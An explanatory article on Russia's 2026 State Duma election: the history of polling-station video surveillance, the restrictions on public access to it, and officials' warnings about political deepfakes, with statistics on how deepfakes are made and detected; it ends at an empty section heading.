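# Ella Pamfilova's deepfake warnings during Russia's 2026 State Duma election

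## The election, the commission and the two remarks

Ella Pamfilova chairs Russia's Central Election Commission (the commission), the federal body that runs Russian elections and announces their results. On 17 September 2026, the day before voting began for the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, she said that intruders could now use AI to replace the picture in live video from polling stations. The parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, reported the remark in *Памфилова предупредила о подмене трансляций с участков с помощью ИИ* (2026). At a briefing two days later, during voting, she showed an AI-generated video of the American rapper Kanye West "voting" and called the production of such material a danger and a threat. Ananeva (2026) reported this for the state news site Vesti in *Памфилова оценила ролик с "голосующим" на выборах в Госдуму Канье Уэстом*.

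Polling-station video is one of the few records of a vote that outsiders can check against the official count, so it matters whether people can trust it. At each polling station, local officials sign a tally sheet that records how many people voted and how many chose each party. Anyone with a full recording of the room can count the people who walked up to the ballot box. If the sheet lists 600 voters but the recording shows only 400, something is wrong with the sheet.

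Ballot stuffing, which means adding ballots that no voter cast, would explain the gap. Suppose a polling station has 1,000 registered voters and 400 of them vote, 200 for party A. Turnout is 40%, and party A has half the vote. If a poll worker then adds 200 ballots for party A, turnout rises to 60% and the party's share rises to two thirds (400 of 600).

Video is useful against this only if it is genuine, and it can be fake in two different ways. A deepfake is video, image or sound made or altered with AI so that a person seems to do or say something they did not. For example, AI could alter a clip of a poll worker straightening her papers so that she seems to stuff the ballot box. Staged footage is a real recording of people acting out an event that did not happen. A few people might hire a hall, set up a ballot box and film one another stuffing it. Software that looks for traces of AI will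 find none in staged footage, because the camera recorded what was in front of it. To expose it, someone has to show that the hall was never a polling station or that the people in it never worked at one.

### The commission and its chair

The commission has 15 members, who serve five-year terms. The president, the State Duma and the Federation Council (the upper house) appoint five each. The current commission began work on 30 March 2026 and kept 12 members from the previous one, whereas only seven had stayed on at the last changeover, in 2021. Ternovoy (2026), in *Russia’s CEC reappointed. What defined the previous lineup?*, takes this to mean that all three appointing bodies were pleased with the commission's work, though Ternovoy, an analyst at the Atlas of Elections project, was not pleased with it himself. One of the three newcomers, Alena Bulgakova, previously ran organisations that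 he says exist to simulate election observation and crowd out real observation.

The 15 members voted unanimously to keep Pamfilova as chair. She has held the post since 2016 and is the first person to get a third term, according to TASS's *Pamfilova becomes first in Russian history to be re-elected as CEC chair*. Before 2016 she was a deputy in the Soviet parliament, a member of the first two State Dumas, head of the presidential commission on human rights and Russia's human rights commissioner. Under her the commission ran the Duma elections of 2016 and 2021, the presidential elections of 2018 and 2024, and the 2020 vote on changes to the constitution.

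That is an unusual background for someone whom critics now associate with rigged results. In *Ella Pamfilova's Record*, Pertsev attributes the change to a new manager in the Kremlin. Her predecessor, Vladimir Churov, had become the face of electoral fraud after the 2011 Duma election, when tens of thousands of people protested in Russian cities and demanded that he go. The Kremlin brought in Pamfilova before the next Duma election. People then saw her as a moderate liberal, and she talked to independent observers and promised a more open system. Pertsev says she kept up those contacts through 2016 and for a while afterwards. Then Sergei Kiriyenko took over domestic politics in the Kremlin and set targets for turnout and for the ruling party's vote, and she adapted. Pertsev is hostile to Pamfilova, but he credits her with the early openness, and the dates fit his account.

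Ternovoy argues that the commission decides very little. In his account, the Presidential Administration takes the political decisions, the security services largely determine which candidates get through, and the telecoms company Rostelecom runs electronic voting with the Moscow mayor's office. If he is right, Pamfilova speaks publicly for a system she has little control over.

### How the vote worked

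The Duma has 450 seats, and each voter votes for both a party list and a district candidate. Party lists compete nationwide for 225 seats. The other 225 represent single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority.

Only parties that win at least 5% of the list vote get list seats, and they divide all 225 among themselves. In 2021, according to the official figures in Felgenhauer's *Kremlin-Backed Forces Sweep Duma Elections*, the ruling party, United Russia, won almost 50% of the list vote and 126 list seats, or 56%. ABC News' *Russia’s parliamentary vote features no real opposition to Putin's policies* (2026), an explainer by the Associated Press, puts the party's 2021 total at more than two thirds of the Duma. United Russia therefore won at least 175 of the 225 districts, which is more than three quarters and a far larger share than it won of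 the list seats.

Over 111 million people could vote in the 2026 election. *Russia wraps up first wartime parliamentary election* (PBS News, 2026) noted that voting ran from Friday 18 to Sunday 20 September, including in Crimea and four Ukrainian regions that Russia has annexed but does not fully control. ABC News reported that the authorities spread voting over three days to raise turnout. Russia first did this in the 2020 constitutional vote and has done it in nearly every election since 2021.

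Critics object to three-day voting on two grounds. The first is that paper ballots must be stored until the count. In 2021, Friday's ballots spent two more days in safe boxes, according to New Eastern Europe (2021). That leaves two nights when a camera may be the only check on what happens to them. The second is pressure on voters. Ternovoy writes that employers tell staff who depend on them to vote on Friday morning and report back. Cameras can't reveal this pressure, because a worker voting under orders looks the same on video as one voting by choice.

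Voters in many places could also vote online through a state platform instead of on paper. This remote electronic voting was an experiment in a few regions until 2022, but by April 2026 about half of Russia's regions used it. In Moscow, even people who vote in person use terminals connected to the same digital system, and Ternovoy says these have replaced paper ballots entirely. This limits what polling-station video can prove. Video from a Moscow station can show how many people went up to a terminal, but not what the system did with their votes, and cameras don't record votes cast by phone.

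### Who could stand

All ten parties on the federal ballot supported President Vladimir Putin's policies. They included United Russia and the "systemic opposition", the usual name for parties such as the Communists that compete for seats but vote with the government on every key issue.

Voters had less choice than in 2021. Russian Election Monitor's *Statement on the Russian election 2026* (2026) reports that parties nominated 27% fewer lists, 25% fewer candidates ran in the districts, and fewer than half as many people nominated themselves. For the first time, no party that had to collect signatures to get on the ballot tried to submit a list.

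Part of the explanation is that many Russians are now barred from standing. Since 2021 the authorities have been able to exclude people for links to organisations they have declared "extremist". They can now also exclude people convicted of organising rallies or spreading "knowingly false" information, and anyone on the register of "foreign agents". Baltic Worlds' *United Russia's hollow victory* cites a June 2021 estimate by the monitoring group Golos that 8% of the electorate had lost the right to run. Ternovoy cites a later estimate by independent observers of more than 10%, or around 11 million people.

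The liberal party Yabloko, the only registered party that opposed the war in Ukraine, was excluded during the campaign itself. It had looked harmless, with 1.34% of the vote in 2021, and the commission registered its list. The party's website traffic, internet searches and poll numbers then jumped, and on 10 August, about two weeks after registration, the Supreme Court struck the list off. ABC News reported that one of the court's reasons was that the party's anti-war position amounted to seeking a violation of Russia's territorial integrity. The party's whole election programme was 40 words long and called for a ceasefire, diplomacy and freedom from fear. A week after the ruling, a court sentenced the party's deputy chair, Lev Shlosberg, to 11 years in prison.

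Courts then began taking Yabloko's district candidates off the ballot too, along with some other strong challengers to United Russia, according to *Russia’s first parliamentary election since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine begins tomorrow* (2026), by the independent Russian outlet Meduza. The commission's reason for letting the party in is less clear. Russian Election Monitor thinks the Kremlin misjudged how many voters were against the war. Sources close to the Kremlin told Meduza that the registration was an experiment, which officials ended once they saw the polling. The accounts are compatible, and both rest on inference or unnamed sources.

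The Kremlin had reasons to be cautious. *Noch eine Scheinwahl in Russland* ("Another sham election in Russia"; Fischer, 2026) lists a front line that hardly moves, Ukrainian strikes deep inside Russia, a weak economy and a worsening public mood. With challengers gone, United Russia's victory was never in serious doubt, and the party won a record number of seats (The Moscow Times, *United Russia Wins Record State Duma Majority*, 2026).

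### Who could watch

Golos, whose name means both "voice" and "vote", was the best-known independent check on Russian elections for 25 years. It trained observers and prepared formal complaints from what citizens reported on its online "Map of Violations". On 14 May 2025 a Moscow court sentenced its co-chair, Grigory Melkonyants, to five years in a penal colony for working with ENEMO, a European network of election monitors that Russia has declared "undesirable". He pleaded not guilty. The Moscow City Court later upheld the sentence, as Caucasian Knot's *The appellate court upheld the sentence of Grigory Melkonyants* reported. According to Ternovoy, the formal pretext for the case was a speech that Melkonyants gave at a session of the commission, at Pamfilova's invitation.

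Golos closed on 8 July 2025. Its leaders said the ruling put everyone involved at risk of prosecution, including people who had only asked the group for legal advice. Some former members were less pessimistic. In Russian Election Monitor's *Election watchdog ‘Golos’ announced shutdown. Is this the end of independent monitoring?* (2025), Stanislav Andreychuk, another former co-chair, says that tens of thousands of trained people had already observed elections and could carry on without the organisation. Some monitoring did continue during the 2026 vote, when a map of violations was again collecting reports. Russian Election Monitor took about 217 cases of coercion and administrative abuse from it.

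According to Pertsev, the only remaining ways to become an observer were through a candidate from one of the systemic parties or with the approval of a public chamber, an official body that is supposed to represent civil society. People on the "foreign agents" register cannot observe at all. Journalists face tighter accreditation rules, and some polling stations keep observers inside a marked-off enclosure, which limits what they can see. The OSCE, the European security organisation whose election observers carry the most weight internationally, could not send a mission to the 2021 Duma election or the 2024 presidential election.

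Pamfilova described the situation very differently. Vedomosti's *Памфилова заявила об ажиотаже среди иностранных наблюдателей* (2026) reported that on the first day of voting she spoke of a rush of interest among foreign observers, many of whom had come to Russia. On the last day she denied that polling stations had turned observers away en masse. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Памфилова* (2026) carried her denial under a headline that called reports of this "fakes", meaning reports that the commission rejects rather than AI-generated material.

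Pamfilova's general claim was that the electoral system is open. At an event in Yekaterinburg on 13 September, she said the commission had fulfilled a task that Putin set in 2010–2012, when in her view the West was using non-governmental organisations to push Russia towards a "colour revolution", the Kremlin's term for a foreign-backed uprising. *ЦИК удалось сделать избирательную систему России прозрачной, заявила Памфилова* (Zakharova, 2026) quotes her description of the goal as a "maximally transparent, open electoral system" whose legitimacy nobody would doubt. On 17 September, in the same speech as her warning about live video, she said the commission had done everything to balance security against openness. *В ЦИК обещали обеспечить открытость выборов, несмотря на сложности и угрозы* (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, 2026) reports that she called openness one of the foundations of public trust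 in elections.

The principle is hard to fault, but it does not describe September 2026 well, at least if openness means that people with no stake in the result can check it. The country's main independent monitor had closed under threat of prosecution, and the parties that could still send observers were ones that vote with the government. The commission had also put captchas and encryption on its results portal, which made it harder for analysts to download the figures and test them. Ternovoy lists the end of public video streaming from polling stations among the changes of the previous five years, so ordinary voters could not open the live pictures that Pamfilova was warning about.

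## 2012 to 2026: polling-station cameras and who may watch them

Russia put cameras in its polling stations because of the protests against the 2011 Duma election. Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, ordered webcams for all 95,000 stations before the presidential election of 4 March 2012. Anyone with an internet connection could pick a station and watch it live. The Moscow Times' *Voting Monitor Slams Russia’s Election Livestream Restrictions* (2021) puts the cost at half a billion dollars, or a little over $5,000 per station. Putin wanted the pictures online "so that the country can see what is happening" beside each ballot box. Golos (2021) quoted these words back to him in an open letter.

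In a speech to an OSCE meeting in Vienna that July, Churov, Pamfilova's predecessor, said that the camera system had fully justified itself and that officials planned to use it again in October. He said that technicians had installed nearly 200,000 cameras, two at each station, and that about 99.3% of the stations with cameras had been on air. Some 3.5 million people watched. The system recorded 500 years of video, or roughly a day per camera. Churov also reported more than 100 hacking attacks during the day, from almost all over the world, but he didn't treat them as a reason to close the site.

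### What people found in the recordings

Nobody could watch 500 years of video on election day. Live viewing requires too many people, as Russian Election Monitor's *No public video broadcast from the polling stations during the September elections* (2021) points out, and most discoveries of fraud came from people who reviewed the recordings afterwards. A volunteer can rewind a recording to the moment when a poll worker leaned over the ballot box, or play the whole day at high speed to count the voters and check the tally sheet.

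The volunteer has to leave ballots cast at home out of the comparison, because officials collect them in a portable box and those voters never appear on camera. Counting also misses "carousel" voting, in which organised groups vote several times, because each ballot still matches a person walking up to the box. To detect it, someone has to recognise faces that reappear.

In 2012 people could easily get the recordings by requesting them from the digital ministry's archive, and hundreds of videos of ballot stuffing and other fraud soon appeared online. Russian Election Monitor says this left election officials "somewhat stunned" and that they froze the broadcasts for four years. Pamfilova brought the broadcasts back after becoming chair in 2016.

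The 2018 presidential election is the best-documented case. By then officials released recordings only in exceptional cases, so independent observers found a way to record the public streams automatically and collected video from more than 8,000 polling stations. Golos published its analysis that year, and Russian Election Monitor reports the two main results. At half of the stations whose recordings observers could review, the official turnout was more than 20% too high. Officials followed the full vote-counting procedure at only 11% of stations.

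An error of that size is too big to blame on a volunteer who looked away for a minute. If 500 people really voted at a station, a 20% excess means that the tally sheet showed 600. (The summary doesn't make clear whether the figure means per cent or percentage points. At a station with 1,000 registered voters, an excess of 20 percentage points would put 700 on the sheet.)

The finding is much weaker evidence about Russia as a whole. The 8,000 stations were spread unevenly across the country, and Russian Election Monitor's *Video surveillance*, a glossary article, says that monitoring groups studied recordings from the regions with the most reports of fraud. The true national share of stations with inflated turnout was therefore probably well below half. The summary also doesn't give the number of recordings observers reviewed out of the 8,000, so "half" can't be turned into a number of stations.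 Unlike the statistical estimates of fraud covered in a later section, the recordings provided evidence about particular stations, which anyone with the same file could check by counting again.

Officials did little in response. *Elections In A Vacuum*, a September 2021 article by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), says that the commission cancelled the results at seven polling stations because of scenes caught on camera in 2018, including ballot stuffing, carousel voting and people voting with someone else's documents. Yet according to Russian Election Monitor, the commission reacted negatively to the observers' report and took no action on it, and courts often refused to accept video as grounds for overturning a result. Both accounts could be true if the commission acted on a few blatant scenes but ignored the turnout counts. That would have been convenient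 for the commission, since footage of ballot stuffing discredits one station, while the counts suggested a problem at a large share of the stations observers had reviewed.

### How the commission closed the public feed

Officials restricted access to the recordings before they restricted access to the live video. Ahead of the 2016 Duma election, the commission let each regional election commission set its own procedure for releasing recordings. Ahead of the 2018 election, it required anyone who wanted a recording to apply to the regional commission and name the violation they suspected. The regional commission usually found no violation and so released nothing, even though voters often needed the recording to show that there had been one.

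The volunteers got around these rules by recording automatically. In 2019 the authorities made this harder by adding a captcha to the public site. They also limited each citizen to recordings from the station where he or she was registered to vote. Russian Election Monitor reports that activists bypassed the captcha and kept recording.

On 14 July 2021, two months before that year's Duma election, the commission abolished the public site. It kept the closed "service portal", which had always existed alongside the public site and let election commissions, parties and candidates watch live pictures and work with stored recordings.

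The commission's main argument against public broadcasts was their cost. Voting now took three days instead of one, and according to a Yabloko press release, Pamfilova said broadcasting all of it online would cost Moscow almost 1 billion roubles. The party's chair, Nikolai Rybakov, replied that the city could save about as much by skipping its artificial flowers and spruce branches for New Year. Golos had more substantial objections: the commission had published no calculations, the state had already paid for the cameras, and the commission had stopped regions from funding public broadcasts out of their own budgets.

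Three days and two nights produce more video than one day, so Golos overstated one part of its case when it wrote that the cost of storing video should not increase. But the authorities were going to film and store it all anyway, so closing the public site saved only the cost of delivering the video to ordinary viewers. If money was the real obstacle, it's hard to see why a region willing to pay should not have been allowed to.

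Pamfilova also questioned whether the viewers justified the expense. She called them "sofa observers", and Golos complained that she had described the broadcasts as satisfying their curiosity. Golos cites digital ministry figures that 2 million people a day watched in 2018, with 331,000 watching at the peak. The commission suggested that people who wanted to watch go to their regional public chamber. This was odd advice because the commission had justified three-day voting as a way to prevent crowding during the pandemic.

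Her third argument was national security. In August 2021 Golos found this hard to understand and proposed showing the video only to Russian citizens, through the state's public services website. The argument has become stronger since then. Russia is at war, Ukraine strikes targets deep inside the country, and live video from tens of thousands of public buildings could help an attacker. In July 2026 Pamfilova said that moving the video to a special portal had prevented many provocations and reduced the threat from "our enemies" (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, *Более 88 тысяч помещений оснастят камерами в единый день голосования*, 2026). But national security is a much stronger reason to restrict live video than to keep recordings from the public weeks after the vote, and the commission began restricting recordings years before the full-scale invasion.

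Melkonyants, then co-chair of Golos, gave a simpler explanation for the decision. In a statement on the Golos website, which The Moscow Times quoted, he said officials wanted to keep video observers from noticing falsifications that would "spread online once again". No one has produced a document that shows this motive, but the sequence of restrictions supports his explanation. The authorities tightened access to recordings after the exposures of 2012, and made automatic recording harder the year after volunteers had used it to collect thousands of videos.

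Yabloko sued the commission in the Supreme Court, arguing that Article 55 of the constitution allows only a federal law to limit citizens' rights, so the commission could not do so by its own decision (Yabloko, 2021). The court dismissed the suit within days. It held that the law on Duma elections lets the commission set the procedure for video surveillance, and reasoned that Yabloko had lost nothing because the party would still have access to the video. It also held that only the Constitutional Court could examine the law itself, so it never decided whether closing the broadcasts was constitutional.

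That access was narrow. Golos did the sums for the 2021 election, when 45,800 polling stations were due to transmit a live picture:

- A party's federal headquarters could watch 20 stations at once.
- Each of its regional branches could watch four more, which makes 340 for a party with branches in all 85 regions.
- Each of its district candidates could also watch four, which makes 900 for a party with candidates in all 225 districts.

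Even a party that combined all of this could watch at most 1,260 stations, or under 3%. A party with few candidates could watch far fewer. According to Russian Election Monitor, only observers from the state-controlled Civic Chamber had unlimited access.

Videos of apparent fraud still appeared. RFE/RL reported that the political analyst Andras Toth-Czifra counted a "really shocking number" of them on the first day of voting in September 2021. In one, from polling station 475 in Bryansk region, a person with a jacket over their head seemed to put at least a dozen ballots into a box. RFE/RL noted that nobody could independently verify the claims of the people who posted these videos. In 2018, anyone who doubted a clip from a polling station could look for the same minute in a volunteer's recording of the stream. Under the new system, officials held the full recording, so the public usually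 had nothing to check a short clip against and could not use the clip to count a day's voters.

### From the camera to the archive in 2026

The state telecoms company Rostelecom installed the cameras and carried the pictures. Its accounts of the work in two regions, Tyumen and Sverdlovsk, show how the system operated:

| Stage | What happened there | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Two cameras per site filmed the tables where voters got ballots, the ballot boxes, the stored ballots and the count | Rostelecom installed and maintained them in rooms run by local election officials |
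| Local recording | A memory card inside each camera kept a copy | Rostelecom supplied the equipment, which stayed in the polling station |
| Network | Protected channels carried the video out of the building | Rostelecom |
| Portal | The closed service portal showed the live picture | The commission set the rules for access |
| Viewer | Commission members and observers watched on the portal or on screens in observation centres | The commission and the regional centres |
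| Archive | Cloud servers stored the recordings | Rostelecom, in its own data centres |

Rostelecom put 954 cameras at 477 sites in Tyumen region, according to Newsprom's *"Ростелеком" подготовил систему видеонаблюдения за выборами в Тюменской области* (2026). Sverdlovsk region had almost 3,000 cameras. Their video also went to a large screen in a public observation centre in Yekaterinburg, according to API-Ural's *Видеонаблюдение «Ростелекома» связало в единую систему участки для голосования в Свердловской области* (2026).

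The memory card stores a second copy of the video before it leaves the room. Churov described a similar arrangement in 2012, in which the equipment recorded locally if a connection failed and technicians later added the file to the common archive. If someone altered the video further along the network, comparing it with the copy on the card would reveal the change. But an outsider would need both copies, and officials and Rostelecom held them.

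Officials gave different figures for how long the recordings would be kept. Pamfilova said the commission keeps them for at least a year after it publishes the results. Officials in Tyumen said Rostelecom's data centres would store them for three months after the official result. The commission may keep its own copies for longer, but neither account mentions this. The difference could matter to anyone who challenges a result, because a court case can take longer than three months.

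### How many stations had a live picture

Pamfilova said on 17 September that polling stations in every region would have video surveillance, as Lenta.ru's *Памфилова заявила о вероятности дипфейков в прямом эфире* (2026) reported. That evening she said that 100% of polling stations had equipment for "video surveillance and video recording". RIA Novosti's *Памфилова запустила видеостену для трансляции с избирательных участков* (2026) quoted her, but also gave the commission's figure for video surveillance, which was a little over 43,000 polling stations and territorial commissions (the offices one level up, which collect the stations' results). In July she had said that the authorities would equip more than 88,000 such premises.

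Most likely, "surveillance" and "recording" mean different things. About 43,000 sites would have had cameras that sent live video to the portal, and the remaining 45,000 or so would have had only a device that recorded on site. The 2021 figures support this reading, since only 45,800 stations were due to transmit live that year, out of a national total of well over 90,000 in 2012. Pamfilova's 100% would then be accurate, but about half of the premises would have had no live video for an intruder to replace. A party could not watch those stations from its headquarters, so it would need an observer in the room or the recording afterwards.

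### Who could watch in 2026

Pamfilova said that observers all over the country could see what was happening at polling stations around the clock. United Russia announced that its federal "situation centre" had access to the commission's video surveillance, according to RAPSI's *"Единая Россия" запустила ситуационный центр по наблюдению за выборами* (2026). The party had lawyers on duty at the federal centre, ran similar centres in all 89 regions that Russia counts as its own, and said it had more than 100,000 observers at polling stations. Lev Zakirov, the head in Moscow region of New People, a smaller party on the ballot, also said that cameras were available around the clock, in an interview with Regions.ru, *Камеры доступны круглосуточно* (2026).

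Neither party said how many stations' video feeds it could open at once, so it is unclear whether the limits of 2021 still applied. Such limits would affect a party with a few hundred observers, which depends on the video, far more than one with 100,000 people in polling stations, which hardly needs it.

Ordinary voters had no website where they could watch the cameras. Pamfilova said the video would go to the service portal, the screens in the commission's information centre and the public observation centres in the regions. The most visible screen was a video wall that she switched on shortly before the first polling stations opened. It stood in the atrium of the commission's building in Moscow and ran for the three days of voting, as Govorit Moskva's *На Камчатке и Чукотке открылись первые участки для голосования на выборах в ГД* (2026) reported. A voter might have been able to visit a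 regional observation centre, as the commission had suggested in 2021, but someone else would have controlled the screen.

Russian officials and news agencies call the polling-station video a *translyatsiya*. English reports usually translate this as "broadcast", but the Russian word also covers video shown only on a closed site. In that sense, there was a live broadcast from roughly half of the country's polling stations in September 2026. Only election officials, party staff, candidates and approved observers could watch it. Members of the public at home could see only what one of these viewers, or someone with a phone in the polling station, posted.

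## 2023 to August 2026: political deepfakes in Russia and the law on AI in campaigning

Political deepfakes became much more common in Russia over the three years before the 2026 election. Faked videos spread through the same messaging channels and social networks as clips from polling stations.

ANO Dialog Regions, an organisation that searches Russian media and social networks for false information, gives a count of deepfakes by quarter in its 2026 slide deck *Опыт противодействия АНО "Диалог Регионы" генеративному контенту*:

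| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 24 |
| 2024 | 4 | 5 | 46 | 29 | 84 |
| 2025 | 68 | 93 | 178 | 288 | 627 |

The total rose more than sevenfold in 2025, and nearly half of that year's deepfakes appeared in the last three months. Elections don't explain the pattern. Russia held a presidential election in March 2024, and Dialog Regions found four deepfakes across all subjects that quarter. In 2025 the regional elections were in mid-September, but the count was highest in the following quarter.

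### What the count can't show

Dialog Regions is formally an autonomous non-profit organisation (ANO), but it is not a neutral observer. The US Treasury sanctioned it in September 2024 for its part in online influence campaigns that the Treasury said the Russian government directed. The one deepfake that Dialog Regions describes in the slides shows a resident of Kursk harshly criticising the authorities on the state news channel Rossiya 24. That clip may well be fake, but an organisation with this outlook has little reason to look for deepfakes that flatter the authorities or attack their critics, so the count may miss some.

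The figures also depend on how well the organisation could detect deepfakes. It trained its detection models more than 70 times in two years, and by late 2025 it was probably catching videos that it would have missed in early 2024. Better detection therefore likely explains some of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since the tools for making deepfakes became much better and cheaper over the same period. Nobody outside the organisation can separate the two effects.

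The unit of counting is also unclear. Dialog Regions reports 8 million "fakes" of every kind in 2025, down from 12 million in 2023. The 8 million probably includes every repost of a false story, while the 627 deepfakes are probably separate videos. If both figures counted the same thing, deepfakes would make up about one fake in 13,000. The figure of 627 also doesn't measure audience size, and one video may have had millions of viewers while another had a few dozen.

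The slides also don't show how many of the 627 concerned elections. Most of them probably concerned politics or the war. In *«Ах, обмануть меня не трудно…»*, Shomova (2025), a political scientist at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, cites an estimate that 89% of Russian-language deepfakes in 2025 involved politics, the security agencies or state security. The estimate comes from an April 2025 article in the newspaper Kommersant, so it can cover only the first few months of the year. Russian experts in the same article said that forgers most often depicted regional governors and that their most common subject was the war.

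### How the fakes are made

In 2025, 81% of the deepfakes (about 508) used face swapping, lip syncing or both. These techniques start from a real recording, which specialists call the donor video. To swap a face, a forger trains software on many pictures of, say, a governor, until it can draw his face from any angle and with any expression. The software then finds the face in each frame of someone else's video and draws the governor's over it, matching the angle and expression, so that an actor at a desk can appear to be the governor giving a speech.

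Lip syncing keeps the governor's own video and changes only the area around his mouth. The forger first makes a new soundtrack, usually with a cloned voice, and software then redraws the governor's lips in each frame to match it.

Another 2%, or about 13 videos, were real, unaltered footage with generated sound laid over it. This is the simplest method, and it works best when viewers can't see the speaker's mouth clearly.

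The remaining 17%, or about 107, came from diffusion models and had no donor video. Developers train such a model by adding random noise to real images and having it predict the noise. To make a video, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, guided by a text prompt. Dialog Regions found no deepfakes of this kind in 2024.

This smaller group matters most for fake polling-station footage. A polling-station camera films a room full of people whose faces are small and who don't speak to it. Changing a face or a mouth won't turn an ordinary scene into ballot stuffing, but a diffusion model can generate the whole room, including a poll worker stuffing the ballot box.

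### How Zefir checks a video

Dialog Regions detects deepfakes with a system called Zefir, which monitors more than 8,000 sources. A broader system covers 81,000 media outlets and 2.4 billion social media accounts. People can also send suspicious material to chatbots.

Zefir transcribes the speech in a video, translates it if necessary, searches for copies and the original recording, and identifies the people who appear. Five machine-learning models look for signs of a deepfake, and another checks whether the voice is machine-generated. The output includes a heat map that colours the suspicious parts of the image and an estimate of which AI models the forger used. Dialog Regions promises a result in under five minutes but gives no error rate alongside that promise, although all detectors of this kind make mistakes.

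Staff pass what they find to journalists, experts and social networks. They also publish rebuttals on the organisation's fact-checking site, Lapsha Media. (*Lapsha* means noodles, and to hang noodles on someone's ears is Russian for fooling them.)

Searching for the original is very effective when a fake was made from an existing video, because anyone can compare the two and find the same desk and shirt but different words. It is useless against a video that a diffusion model generated from a prompt, because no original exists. Dialog Regions listed better detection of "fully synthetic" content as its top task for 2026, which suggests that it began the election year least prepared for the type of fake best suited to a polling station. On its last slide, it warns that technical detection will become far less effective unless people also get better at checking facts.

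### Deepfakes in earlier elections

When Pamfilova warned about live video on 17 September 2026, she added that the commission had recorded cases of people using AI to substitute images and falsify video at previous elections. Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported the remark but named no case. *Предвыборная агитация и искусственный интеллект*, by the Khabarovsk legal scholar Ilinykh (2026), says that as of March 2026 the commission was monitoring for fakes and deepfakes but had not yet reported any results or published statistics on AI in campaigning.

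Researchers have documented several uses of AI in Russian campaigns, most of which fooled nobody. During the 2021 Duma campaign, a video showed the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and a well-known hospital doctor, Denis Protsenko, visiting a young man at home to encourage him to vote. Shomova classes this as unusual advertising because it made no serious attempt to pass for real.

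More AI-generated campaign videos appeared in the regional elections of September 2025. In the Komi Republic, they showed the region's leader walking through the snow under the northern lights with a brown bear. A later video showed them going to Red Square and then to Putin's office in the Kremlin. The political analyst Alexander Kynev drew attention to the Komi videos on his Telegram channel in August 2025. Videos from Chuvashia showed the governor, Oleg Nikolaev, and his team walking out to music with unnaturally large animals behind them. Again, the use of AI was obvious without detection software. Ilinykh cites the Chuvash videos as an example of AI material that people either don't notice or don't complain about.

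The deceptive deepfakes from these years had other subjects:

- In August 2024 a video appeared to show Vyacheslav Gladkov, the governor of Belgorod region on the Ukrainian border, announcing lessons in Ukrainian language and history in all the region's schools. The forger had started from a real address on his official Telegram channel. Lapsha Media covered the fake, and the signs that gave it away were unnatural facial movements and blinking, together with a flat, robotic voice.
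- At the start of August 2025 Oleg Tsaryov, a former Ukrainian member of parliament, seemed to blame an earthquake in Kamchatka on an American "seismic weapon". Tsaryov exposed the video himself and complained that some people had believed it.
- Two weeks later, and a month before the regional elections, the mayor of Belgorod city, Valentin Demidov, seemed to announce preparations for a full evacuation. He too denied it on Telegram.

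In all three cases, which Shomova describes, viewers could check the fake against an original recording, or a well-known person could publicly deny having spoken the words. She recommends both checks, along with looking for visual errors. Neither check would work for a fake of an unnamed woman stuffing a ballot box. The best check would be the recording from the polling station's own camera, which officials held.

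None of these cases shows a polling station. Pamfilova may have known of others, since an election commission receives complaints that never become public. But the published evidence supports her claim about earlier elections only if it includes cartoonish campaign videos, which have little in common with forged footage of voting.

### The Chelyabinsk leaflet

The first Russian court case about AI in campaigning, Ilinykh recounts, concerned a leaflet ordered in 2025 by the Communist Party's branch in Chelyabinsk region. The leaflet showed AI-generated people in the style of Soviet posters, and the party disclosed that AI had made it. On 22 August, about three weeks before the vote, the regional election commission declared the leaflet illegal. Election law bans pictures of children in campaign material, and the commission interpreted it as also banning pictures of anyone else except the party's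 own candidates.

The party went to court, where the main question was whether a picture of someone who doesn't exist counts as a picture of a person. The regional court ruled that it doesn't. It reasoned that a person in the legal sense has a name and other personal data, and that nobody could identify the figures on the leaflet. The party had also shown that it wanted abstract characters and had not used anyone's photograph. The regional prosecutor's office also supported the party.

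The appeal court reversed the decision. It held that the leaflet did contain images of people, and that these were attractive and in a style many voters would find familiar. It relied on a Constitutional Court ruling that campaigning must not manipulate voters or give them a distorted idea of a candidate. Ilinykh considers this a broad reading of the law and attributes it to the lack of AI-specific rules.

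The regional court had the better argument on the wording, at least as Ilinykh reports it, because a rule about images of "physical persons" most naturally protects people who exist. The appeal court's worry about manipulation is reasonable in general but applies poorly to an openly artificial poster. A human artist could have drawn much the same smiling family, and Ilinykh thinks the courts would then have treated the leaflet as a plain violation without much public interest.

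### What officials expected in 2026

In November 2025, almost a year before the Duma election, the commission's secretary, Natalya Budarina, told a congress of observers in Moscow that there would be more deepfakes just before the vote. www1.ru's *Увеличение числа дипфейков перед выборами в Госдуму в 2026 году* reports that she called for special training for election commissions and public observers. She described deepfakes as part of an information war against Russia, alongside cyberattacks and "bureaucratic terrorism", her term for floods of complaints about violations that had not happened.

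In May 2026 Alexander Kharichev, who heads the Presidential Administration's department for monitoring social processes, said that the campaign would be the first to use AI actively and that the risk of material misleading voters was growing. www1.ru's *Presidential Administration Names AI as Key Challenge During State Duma Elections* also quotes Pamfilova, who had earlier called AI in campaigning a "growing challenge" because deepfakes were becoming harder to tell from real recordings. Vladimir Dzhabarov, who chairs the Federation Council's commission on state sovereignty, said that hostile actors were looking for AI specialists and analysts of open sources to help them interfere.

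Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the parliament's newspaper, made the most specific forecast. Shortly before the vote, it predicted that Russia's opponents would try to disrupt the election, with deepfakes of voting violations as their main new tactic.

Budarina and Kharichev's prediction of more deepfakes in September 2026 was likely to come true with or without an election, because Dialog Regions' figures were already rising. The newspaper's forecast was less certain, because no known Russian deepfake had shown a polling station, but it was technically plausible, since diffusion models had made such scenes much easier to produce. It also gave officials an explanation, before anyone had voted, for any videos of ballot stuffing that appeared. Budarina had come close to offering the same explanation when she listed deepfakes together with complaints about "non-existent" violations, as though officials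 could recognise both in advance.

### The law of May 2026

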